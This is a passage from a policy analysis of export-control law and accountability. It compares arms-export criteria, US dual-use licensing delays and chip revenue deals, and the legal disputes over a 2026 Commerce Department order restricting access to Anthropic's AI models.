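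Each country still decides for itself. The accompanying User's Guide, which Etherton and colleagues quote, says governments are "fully entitled to apply their own interpretations". A government that refuses a license has to tell the others. If another government wants to approve an essentially identical sale within three years of the refusal, it must first consult the government that refused, but it can then approve the sale anyway. The EU's Court of Justice has very limited power over foreign policy, so disputes about the criteria mostly go to national courts.

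Ministers applying the same written criteria have reached very different decisions. After Khashoggi's murder, Germany halted arms exports to Saudi Arabia, while France continued them. Italy suspended exports of bombs and missiles to Saudi Arabia in 2019 and revoked the licenses in January 2021. Belgium's highest administrative court annulled several Saudi licenses in 2019 because the regional government had not properly examined Saudi conduct. Some variation is reasonable, since a patrol boat does not carry the same risk as a bomb, but the countries also disagreed about sales to the same buyer in the same war.

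National courts also reached different results on F-35 parts. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court ordered the Netherlands to stop exporting them to Israel because it found a clear risk of serious violations. The government had argued that it could weigh its relations with allies against that risk, much as Reynolds later did. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the appeal court should not have assessed the risk itself. It gave the government six weeks to reconsider the license and kept the ban in place meanwhile.

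The Dutch ruling stopped direct exports to Israel for more than a year and a half, which British judges never did. But the Dutch Supreme Court eventually ruled much as the British judges had in the first CAAT case, requiring the government to decide again properly but leaving the decision in its hands. Dutch companies could also keep supplying other F-35 countries.

### The US emergency of 2019

American law relies more on giving Congress time to object than on a test like Britain's. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the government must notify Congress of major arms sales, usually 30 days before they go ahead, or 15 days for NATO members and a few other allies. Congress can block a sale by passing a resolution, but the president can veto the resolution. The waiting period doesn't apply if the president states that an emergency requires an immediate sale.

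On May 24, 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared such an emergency because of the threat from Iran. He used it to push through 22 arms transfers, worth about $8.1 billion, to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. Some members of Congress had been holding up part of the package over civilian deaths in Yemen. Congress passed three resolutions against the sales, but Trump vetoed them in July and the Senate failed to override him.

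The State Department's inspector general reported in August 2020 that Pompeo had followed the law. The Act did not define an emergency, and the inspector general did not assess whether there had been one. The inspector general also found that the department had not fully assessed the risk of civilian casualties. Trump had dismissed the previous inspector general, Steve Linick, during the investigation.

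Other secretaries of state used the exception before and after Pompeo. Antony Blinken, who served under a Democratic president, used it twice in December 2023 to send ammunition to Israel, so both parties have a reason to leave the word "emergency" undefined. The FRONTIER Act's casualty and damage thresholds for emergency restrictions on AI would be stricter, but someone would still have to predict whether a model would cross them.

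### What the criteria constrained

Written criteria had more effect on how ministers decided than on which major sales they approved. British officials had to investigate past air strikes, and a minister had to announce an exception that his predecessors might have made in private. In the prominent cases, ministers kept the power to judge the risk themselves, and in Britain and the United States they could also lawfully bypass the normal rules.

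These cases probably make criteria look weaker than they are. Campaigners sue over the sales that matter most to governments, which ministers are least willing to block. Officials may apply the same criteria more strictly to an obscure company selling rifle sights. Britain's 5% refusal rate is consistent with that, but it does not show how many of those refusals officials would have made without criteria.

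The wording of criteria also affects how tightly they bind officials. One test in the American pathogen rules is whether a person has a serious criminal conviction, which a clerk can look up. The "clear risk" test for arms exports requires a prediction, and judges are reluctant to replace a minister's prediction with their own. AI access criteria based on ownership, convictions and proof of consent from the owners of target systems would bind officials more tightly. A general test of whether an applicant is likely to misuse the model would leave officials nearly as free as they were in June 2026.

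Judges might defer less to ministers over access to AI models than over arms sales, since most applicants would be companies, hospitals and researchers, not foreign governments. But they would need to rule much faster. CAAT waited three and a half years for its first victory and another four for the final ruling against it. If open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, a comparable model could be available to everyone before a court rules on a refusal.

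## What does dual-use export licensing show about routine decisions?

Courts have examined only a few arms sales, because few are controversial enough for anyone to sue. Most export licensing is routine. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles about 30,000 applications a year to export dual-use goods such as advanced chips, sensors and chemicals. Career staff decide most of them under published rules and pass disputed cases upward. Since 2025, senior officials have taken over some of these decisions and set aside some of the rules.

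### From product code to license

An exporter first classifies its product using BIS's Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item a code based on its technical properties. The code and the destination usually determine whether the exporter needs a license. Unlisted products rarely need one unless they are going to a sanctioned country, a forbidden use or a customer on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that BIS considers a security or foreign policy risk. A listed product may qualify for a license exception, a standing permission for exports that meet published conditions. Exporters therefore settle many questions by reading the regulations, without a decision from BIS.

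An exporter who doesn't qualify for a license exception applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which can refer the application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Each department recommends approving it, denying it or returning it without action. Executive Order 12981, which President Bill Clinton issued in 1995, sets out what happens if they disagree, and Congress later wrote the order's timelines into law.

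| Stage | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First review | BIS | 9 days |
| Referral | Defense, State and Energy make recommendations | 30 days |
| Operating Committee | The chair, a Commerce official, decides after hearing the departments | 14 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
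| President | The president decides | 5 days to appeal |

Together, the limits give officials 90 days to decide an application or send it to the president. The count pauses only in certain circumstances, such as when BIS is waiting for the applicant to answer a question. If a department misses its 30-day deadline, the order treats it as having no objection. BIS faces no comparable consequence if it holds up an application itself.

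The regulations also tell officials to presume approval for some products and destinations, presume denial for others, and review each remaining case on its merits. Officials still have to judge whether the buyer is telling the truth and whether the goods might end up with somebody else. Four departments with different priorities share that judgment. Commerce promotes trade, for example, while Defense worries about foreign armies. An applicant with friends in one department can still lose if another objects and wins the vote at a higher level.

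Departments can share licensing decisions effectively only if they see the same evidence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (2025) that BIS did not give the other departments ready access to all the relevant information, which was scattered across several classified and unclassified systems. Officials in those departments also said BIS had sometimes removed agreed license conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendations, but these problems show that the department running the process keeps a lot of influence.

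### Volume and speed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 license applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, up from 60 days in 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. In fiscal 2023, it processed nearly 38,000 applications in an average of 38 days and approved 85% of them, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). The other 15% includes both denials and applications that BIS returned without action.

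Some evidence suggests that staff followed the rules in these decisions. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024) found that licensing officers adequately reduced the risk of wrongly approving exports to China. Its auditors checked 76 of the 17,801 China applications that BIS approved over five years and found none that broke the regulations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*.

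That is reassuring but not conclusive. If the auditors chose the 76 at random, up to about 4% of the approvals, or roughly 700 licenses, could still have broken the rules. The auditors also checked only whether officers had followed the regulations, not what Chinese buyers did with the goods.

### The backlog

By August 2025, thousands of license applications were pending. Licenses to export chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain took an average of 76 days in the first half of that year, according to industry figures that Transport Topics reported.

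The delays continued into 2026. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, surveyed technology exporters between January and March. In its *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56% of respondents reported average waits of more than 180 days, and a third reported more than 300. In August, the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* reported that some applications had been pending for one to two years. Only 30% of the companies it surveyed thought BIS largely or moderately followed its own procedures and timelines.

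These surveys probably exaggerate the typical delay. CSIS received only 31 substantive responses, mostly from large semiconductor companies, and the firms with the worst experiences had the most reason to answer. But the official average probably understates the delay, because it covers only applications that BIS has finished. An application that has been pending for two years doesn't raise the average until BIS decides it.

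In the official figures, nearly all the increase in the average had happened by 2024, before Trump returned to office. Critics usually compare 2025 with 2023, which can wrongly attribute that increase to his administration. In 2025, licensing became less predictable and officials processed fewer applications.

Understaffing was part of the cause. According to GAO, BIS's licensing division had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, although its work had grown considerably. A July letter to BIS on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026) attributed major delays to the loss of roughly 20% of the Commerce Department's staff. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) also points to turnover and the 43-day government shutdown in late 2025.

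Senior officials caused some of the delay. Several companies told CSIS that applications, mainly for China, appeared to be stuck at the final approval stage while BIS's leaders worked out their policy. Career staff had apparently done their part, but the law's 90-day limit did not force the leaders to decide.

BIS's leaders defend a tougher approach. They accuse the Biden administration of "rubber-stamping" applications and say it granted more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List. At that pace BIS would have granted almost 400 in the last nine months of 2025, but it granted 16. Refusal may well have been the right decision in many of these cases, but a swing that large suggests that the written policies left room for either result. An applicant would have learned more about its chances from knowing who was in charge than from reading the policies.

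Several companies told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to find out where their applications stood. A small water company that applied for access to an AI model under a similar system could not afford to do the same. CSIS recommends giving career staff more authority over routine and low-risk cases, which would leave senior officials more time for sensitive ones.

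### A license for a share of the revenue

In April 2025, officials told the chipmaker Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip in China. They used an is-informed letter, as Lutnick later did with Anthropic. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier limits, so the letter closed a market that the published rules had left open. In July the company said the government had assured it that it would get licenses.

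On August 11, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from the chips they sold to China under the new licenses. He said he had first asked for 20%. No regulation contained either figure. At the end of August, Nvidia told investors that officials expected 15% or more but had not published any rule requiring it.

Critics had two main legal objections. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) the Supreme Court struck down a charge on exported cargo because it was based on the cargo's value rather than the services the exporter used. A charge based on a percentage of revenue has the same flaw. The Export Control Reform Act also bars the government from charging a fee to process or consider a license application.

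The government had possible answers to both. It could call the payment a voluntary agreement instead of a tax or fee, although a payment that a company makes to get a license is barely voluntary. The government could also argue that Nvidia's chips were not exports from an American state, since they come mostly from factories in Taiwan. The companies had little reason to test these arguments in court because they wanted the sales.

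On December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, and that the United States would receive 25%. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. Trump separately imposed a 25% tariff on some advanced chips entering the United States. Because the new policy required testing in the United States before export, the tariff would apply to chips made in Taiwan on their way to China. This let the government collect its share as an import duty, which the Constitution allows. An opponent could still argue that the duty was really an export tax, because the chips entered the country only to leave it again.

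The January policy had some real conditions. According to the text in the Federal Register, a company could ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it shipped to customers for use in the United States. The buyer also had to screen its own customers so that forbidden parties could not use the chips remotely. Other chipmakers could read these conditions, unlike those of the August deal, but officials published them five weeks after Trump announced the outcome. In late February, Nvidia said officials had approved small quantities of the H200 for China, but it had not yet earned any revenue from them.

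The chips were controlled because they were useful to the Chinese military, and the payments did not make them any less useful. The payments gave the government a financial reason to approve sales. If the government took a share of what a laboratory earned from each trusted user, it would have the same reason to approve a doubtful applicant who planned to spend a lot.

### Limits for the whole world

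The Biden administration had tried the opposite approach. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, it published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions based on where the buyer was based and how much computing power it wanted. It also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

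Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes three tiers:

| Tier | Buyers based in | Advanced chips | Weights of the strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Almost no limit | Few restrictions |
| 2 | Most other countries | Up to a cap, then a presumption of denial | Presumption of denial, with an exception for Tier 1 companies that stored them securely |
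| 3 | China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

The rule measured chips by total processing performance, which combines their speed with the precision of their calculations. A Tier 2 company could buy 26.9 million units of this performance a year without a license, or about 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips. Officials would also presume approval for purchases by each Tier 2 country up to a total of 790 million units, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 to 2027. Data center operators could get more if they qualified as pre-approved buyers.

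The controls on weights applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. BIS expected to have to raise that threshold, but it also included an exemption that would adjust automatically. A closed model was exempt if it was less powerful than the best open-weight model, since a foreign buyer could already download something better. Criteria for AI access could likewise relax once a comparable open model came out.

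Nvidia and other companies opposed the rule. Its tiers were crude because they grouped some NATO and European Union members, Israel and Singapore with countries that US officials considered likely smuggling routes. A Polish company with excellent security faced limits that a careless German company did not. According to Kharon, when BIS later abandoned the rule, the agency said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

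But the Polish company could have worked out from the text how many chips it could buy. The Trump administration preferred to negotiate country by country, and BIS counts technology agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among its 2025 achievements. Negotiators can consider a country's circumstances, which the tiers mostly did not allow for. Negotiation also favors governments with something to offer in return.

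### Repeal by press release

Companies were due to start complying with most of the Diffusion Rule on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, Commerce announced in a press release that it had told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It promised to publish a formal repeal and a replacement, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

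BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). The Diffusion Rule therefore remained in the Code of Federal Regulations a year after the press release, and Commerce was still not enforcing it.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether Commerce could do this without telling Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must submit a new rule to both chambers and to GAO before the rule can take effect, and Congress can then vote to cancel it. Commerce argued that the press release was only a first step toward repeal and a statement of how it would use its enforcement discretion.

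GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), an opinion issued on May 12, treated the two parts of the press release separately. The planned repeal was not yet a final action, so Congress had nothing to review. But the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was final and applied to everyone. It suspended license requirements that Commerce had imposed by regulation, so it was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

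GAO accepted that agencies can set priorities for enforcement. In 2018, for example, it found that a Justice Department memo on prosecuting illegal entry did not need to go to Congress, because the memo did not change people's legal rights or duties. Commerce went further and acted as though legal duties no longer existed. BIS also weakened its own case by listing the press release under "regulatory changes" in its annual report.

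The opinion had little immediate effect because GAO cannot order an agency to enforce a rule. According to The Regulatory Review's *Getting the Most Out of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), Congress treats such an opinion as if the agency had submitted the rule that day, which allows members to use the Act's special procedures to vote the rule down. But the president can veto the resolution, and Trump was unlikely to sign one against his own administration's policy.

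Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the Diffusion Rule, because it was still the law and the government has five years to bring a case. A company that relied on the press release in 2025 could in theory have faced penalties under the next president.

The press release also created doubt about an older control. Since 2023, companies headquartered in China had needed a license for advanced chips, even for chips going to a subsidiary elsewhere. The Diffusion Rule had moved part of that requirement to a different section of the regulations, so it was unclear whether the requirement still applied after Commerce stopped enforcing the rule. More than a year later, on May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

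BIS repealed most of the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, 18 months after the press release. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the repeal removed the control on model weights but kept a few other provisions. So when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June, BIS still had a written control on frontier model weights, which it had publicly promised not to enforce.

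The new rule also added controls on data centers that sell computing power to Chinese companies, a change relevant to the legal dispute over remote access. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). The Treasury does not review ordinary licenses, and its role alongside the Council shows that decisions about the rules had also moved to a higher level.

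Commerce did not need the shortcut. Congress lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) change export regulations without first asking for public comment, and BIS had properly suspended another rule during the same period. In September 2025, it extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies owned by listed organizations. In November, after a trade truce with China, it published a one-year suspension, which BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) later prolonged to January 10, 2027. Exporters knew what the law was and when the suspension would end, even if critics could object to trading away a security rule.

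The Diffusion Rule was also unusually easy to abandon because an outgoing administration had issued it in its last days and most of its requirements had never applied to anyone. The ban on giving dangerous pathogens to restricted persons has lasted much longer, partly because Congress wrote it into a statute and several agencies apply it every day. But even a statute needs someone to enforce it, as the companies' waits beyond the 90-day limit show.

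Written criteria are likely to protect applicants from unfair refusals better than they protect the public from unwise approvals, because people are less likely to challenge officials who ignore a rule in an applicant's favor. When Commerce stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, the companies with the lawyers and information to complain were the ones it regulated, and they were pleased. If officials quietly ignored a legal bar on giving AI models to convicted hackers, the approved users would not object either, and their future victims would not know. A qualified hospital that was wrongly refused would know at once and could cite the criteria it met.

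A statute on AI access could narrow that gap by letting officials suspend a criterion only through a published order with an end date. It could also send overdue applications to an independent reviewer rather than approve them automatically, which would be reckless for a model that can write exploits. Officials then could not refuse a hospital by never answering it.

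## Who can be held to account for a decision?

A hospital that wrongly loses access to a model needs to know who made the mistake and how to get the decision changed. Under case-by-case approval, the person responsible should be easy to find, because a named minister signs the decision and can lose their job over it. In an agency, several departments may share a vote and blame one another, and in a laboratory, unknown staff apply a policy that somebody else wrote. This clear responsibility is the best argument for letting an official decide, and it would matter even more to people harmed by a user who should never have been approved.

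### A name on the letter

The events of June 2026 partly support the argument. Lutnick signed the letters to Anthropic, so members of Congress knew whom to question. But knowing who made a decision is of limited use without knowing what the decision was or the reasons for it. The Commerce Department did not announce the June 12 order. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the public learned of it from Anthropic. People could read the text only after Bloomberg published it on June 16.

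Even the text of Lutnick's letter did not mention cybersecurity, according to Gizmodo, although officials had acted on Amazon's report of a bypass. Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence instead. Both reasons could be true, since a spy agency might use the same bypass, but Anthropic could hardly rebut a finding that Lutnick had not put in writing.

Responsibility also became less clear. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that Trump's order gave Commerce only a consultative role in setting up the tests, and says it was unclear who would have the final say. When five senators asked in August who made these decisions, they wrote to six officials: three cabinet secretaries, the White House chief of staff and the heads of two White House offices. Later that year, senators also wrote to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whom the Senate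 Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* identifies as chair of a White House AI task force.

Voters cannot remove a commerce secretary. The president can, but the Constitution bars Trump from another term, so voters can punish only his party. The House can impeach a cabinet secretary, as it did in 1876 and 2024, but the Senate convicted neither. British ministers have to face Parliament, yet Waldegrave kept his cabinet post after the Scott report, and the government won the vote on it by 320 to 319. The threat of removal may deter a minister from approving a user who might cause a disaster. It does little for a water company that a minister wrongly refused, because no minister loses a cabinet post over one such refusal. If anything, it encourages ministers to refuse too many applicants.

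### The legal grounds for the June 12 letter

A company could instead ask a judge whether the official had the power to act. Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), and the regulation on military intelligence users, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, which was a poor fit for a worldwide order.

The Act was a better basis, because its provision on interim controls gives the example of informing a company that it needs a license. But the government is supposed to identify the emerging technologies it controls through a process involving several agencies and public notice. In its letter, Representative Liccardo's office asked whether Commerce had gone through that process and, if not, what allowed Commerce to skip it.

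Lutnick also had to show that using a model counts as an export. BIS's three advisory opinions suggested otherwise, but they concerned ordinary cloud services, and BIS can change its advice more easily than its regulations.

The regulations were a bigger obstacle. A deemed export occurs only when somebody releases "technology" or source code to a foreigner in the United States. As Harvard Law Review explains, BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The regulations also exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

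Commerce could reply that users can copy a model through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the treatment of object code suggests that access to something is not a release merely because it could be copied. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has also suggested that a model's individual answers could be controlled technology if they contain information needed to make controlled items. That might cover some dangerous answers, but Lutnick restricted the models as a whole. His case was stronger for any foreign employees of Anthropic who handled the model weights, since the weights are the technology itself.

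The Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access, had passed the House in January 2026 and was pending in the Senate when Lutnick wrote. The bill is weak evidence that BIS did not already have that power. Judges usually give little weight to bills that have not become law, partly because legislators sometimes propose them just to settle doubt about what the law already allows.

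### What a court could review

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, people harmed by a federal agency's decision can usually ask a court to overturn it if it is arbitrary or the agency skipped required steps. Another provision of the export law, 50 U.S.C. 4821, exempts export controls from most of the Act, so Commerce does not have to seek public comment on its export rules, and courts cannot apply the Act's ordinary tests to its export decisions.

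A company can still argue that an official violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded the powers Congress granted. The second argument is hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese company challenged its place on the Entity List. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, required the company to show that Commerce had violated a clear and specific prohibition in the statute, and refused to suspend the listing. A judge might therefore agree that using Fable 5 is probably not an export and still let an order like Lutnick's stand.

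Wilbur Ross, an earlier commerce secretary, said he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights law. The Supreme Court ruled against him in 2019 because the evidence showed that he had contrived this reason. Export controls are exempt from the ordinary rules of review that the Court applied.

Constitutional claims can succeed against national security officials. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing the government's views on military AI. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Lin found no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. But Anthropic had sued in March and waited over five months for the ruling. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Law360) reports that in a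 parallel case, a split panel of the D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain, and that the company asked the court to reconsider. If an official carelessly refused a hospital access to a model, the hospital would have no free speech claim.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an American company, had built its legal software on Fable 5. On June 23 it sued the federal government in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the June 12 order, and signaled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

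Legion said it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress protects from some economic sanctions. The government could have replied that its order covered only foreigners and that Anthropic, not Commerce, had cut off American customers.

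No court ruled on the controls, because Commerce lifted them a week after Legion sued and Legion then dropped the case. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of Legion's lawyers said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Eighteen days was long enough to harm a company that depended on the model, but most lawsuits take longer than that. A later secretary could use Commerce's legal theory again, since no judge has rejected it.

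Lutnick also kept the option of reimposing the controls. His June 30 letter allowed Commerce to reconsider if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). He set no criteria for reconsidering and did not promise notice, a hearing or an appeal. Legion's lawyers wrote this analysis and had an interest in criticizing the order, but the wording they quote from the letter supports them.

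### Questions from Congress and the public

The four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick twelve questions, including what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, and whether he had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily. He partly reopened access to Mythos 5 on the day of their deadline, but no public reply to their letter is known.

On August 3 five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, sent nine requests of their own. In their letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), they asked for the criteria for imposing, narrowing and lifting restrictions, including how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. They also asked which agencies and officials decided on customer access.

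The senators also asked whether affected companies would get notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, deadlines for decisions and some form of reconsideration. They asked how officials recorded informal demands that a company change a model under threat of export controls. That question is useful because courts and Congress cannot review a demand that was never recorded. But "affected companies" seems to mean mainly developers, so even a full answer might not have covered a hospital left off a partner list.

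The senators wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. No public answer has come to light. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators were still seeking answers on October 6 about industry influence on the unreleased framework. Letters like these cannot force a reply. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but the majority party usually controls that power, and Republicans held both chambers throughout this period.

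Twenty-eight organizations wrote to Trump on September 9 asking him to publish the framework. They ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They argued that the framework gave the government power to deny the public access to models, so people needed to know its standards and structure. ARI (2026), an AI policy group and one of the signers, posted the letter.

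A lawsuit has more force. On September 1 the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four federal offices under the Freedom of Information Act. It wanted the framework, the legal authority for it and the names of the participating companies, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government soon released 132 pages but blacked out nearly all of the useful text, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The pages did show that two White House technology officials were involved. The framework itself was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. A judge can still decide whether the government was entitled to withhold so much.

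### What needs to be secret

There is a good case for some secrecy, and the 28 organizations accepted it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that Trump's order requires the cyber tests to be classified but does not require the rest of the framework to be public. The reasons for secrecy differ between parts of the framework, and an independent reviewer could check even the parts that should stay secret.

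| Part of a framework | Case for secrecy | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tests and thresholds | Strong: they could show adversaries what the government can detect | Congressional intelligence committees |
| A laboratory's technical files | Strong: they may contain trade secrets or unfixed weaknesses | Cleared outside experts |
| Intelligence about an applicant | Strong: it could expose a source | A judge and a cleared lawyer for the applicant |
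| Names of trusted partners | Moderate: thieves could use the list to choose targets | Congress, in confidence |
| Conditions for becoming a partner | Weak | Anyone |
| Who decides, by when, and how to appeal | Very weak | Anyone |

Officials who worry that published conditions will help impostors prepare convincing applications can reduce this risk by keeping their verification methods secret. An impostor who knows that partners need a clean ownership record still has to produce one, without knowing how investigators will check it.

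### Reasons and exceptions under written criteria

Written criteria make an official's reasons easier to test. If an official refuses a company for failing condition 4, the company can read condition 4 and show that it passed. American agencies normally have to give at least a brief explanation when they refuse an application. The export exemption removes that duty, but BIS's regulations restore much of it. Before finally denying a license, BIS must tell the applicant its reasons and legal basis, with more detail if national security allows. It must also give the applicant 20 days to respond, whereas Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply with the June 12 order.

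The hospital would still be left out, because the exporter is the one who applies for an export license. Here the exporter would be the laboratory, which might have little reason to fight for one customer. An access statute could avoid this by making the would-be user the applicant, with its own right to be given reasons and to appeal. The appeal should also go to someone outside the department, unlike BIS appeals, which go to an under secretary who works for the commerce secretary.

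The wording of the criteria affects constitutional rights too. American courts protect a government benefit as property only if the law entitles someone to it. A hospital that meets a statute's conditions may therefore have a right to a fair procedure if the agency is required to approve it ("shall"), but probably not if the agency is only allowed to ("may").

Rigid criteria can be unfair to an unusual applicant. English law deals with this through a rule against "fettering" discretion. When Parliament gives ministers discretion, they may adopt a policy, but they must be willing to consider exceptions. In a 1970 case, British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each, and the ministry refused it investment grants because its policy excluded items under £25. The company lost in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, which held that ministers may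 follow a policy as long as they listen to anyone with something new to say.

British ministers may not hand their discretion to someone else. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a court overturned the housing minister's refusal of permission to extract gravel because he had in effect let the agriculture minister decide. A minister who refused access to every AI user an intelligence agency objected to could lose in court for the same reason. The rule does not apply where Parliament has fixed the answer, since the minister then has no discretion to hand over. Lawmakers who want both predictability and exceptions therefore have to write the power to make exceptions into the statute.

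In *Lumba* (2011), the UK Supreme Court also held that a secret policy was unlawful. The Home Office had a published policy that favored releasing foreign prisoners awaiting deportation, but from 2006 to 2008 it secretly detained nearly all of them. The two prisoners who sued received only nominal damages, because the Home Office could lawfully have detained them anyway. The ruling would still bar ministers from publishing one set of criteria for AI access and using another.

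Written criteria spread responsibility between the legislators who pass them and the agency that applies them. If an approved user causes a disaster, legislators can blame the agency for applying the law badly, and the agency can blame the law. But voters can look up how their representatives voted on the statute, and an investigator can compare the approval with the criteria. These checks may take longer than identifying the minister who signed an approval, but they are more likely to reveal what went wrong.

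### What a contract leaves an applicant

When governments regulate who uses a model, some of the responsibility tends to pass to companies. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that companies become "de facto gatekeepers" who have to judge users' intentions, even though their commercial interests may differ from the public's.

An applicant that a laboratory refuses has no contract to enforce, and American companies can generally choose their customers. Exceptions include laws against refusing people because of their race and antitrust law, which occasionally requires a dominant company to deal with a rival, but neither helps a hospital that a reviewer misjudged. In the European Union, data protection law lets individuals, but not organizations, contest some decisions that a computer makes alone, which might include a failed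 identity check.

Approved users have a contract, but it may not help them much. Anthropic can withdraw cyber access at its "sole discretion". Courts often expect companies to use such powers in good faith, but they rarely override clear wording. Contracts also tend not to cover government intervention fully. Spencer Fane notes that the 18-day shutdown was longer than the brief outages for which customers usually get credits, but perhaps too short to let them terminate their contracts. Legion sued the government instead of Anthropic, which could have argued that it was only obeying the law.

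Legislators can summon a laboratory's executives and change the law, but the public cannot use the Freedom of Information Act to get a private company's records, and voters have no direct power over the company. Its chief executive may be as well known as a minister. Amodei announced Anthropic's November pause himself, so the public knew whom to praise or blame, but only the company's board could dismiss him for it.

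Shareholders have somewhat more power. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Their directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit, and shareholders can sue to enforce that balance if they own at least 2% of the company. Once the company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million of its shares is enough if that is less than 2%. Both companies are preparing to go public, so many pension funds may soon be able to bring such a case, but a hospital that was refused access could sue this way only if it owned enough shares.

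## Which design is easiest to capture or politicize?

An official may make a decision to please a friend even if they sign it, explain it and answer questions about it. This can happen through capture, which favors the industry whichever party is in power, or through politicization, which can help or hurt the industry.

| Design | Route to capture | Route to politicization |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case approval | Companies that can phone a minister influence the decision | The minister rewards supporters or punishes critics |
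| Codified criteria | Large companies help write conditions that small ones can't meet | Legislators write conditions that favor allies, or officials bend vague ones |
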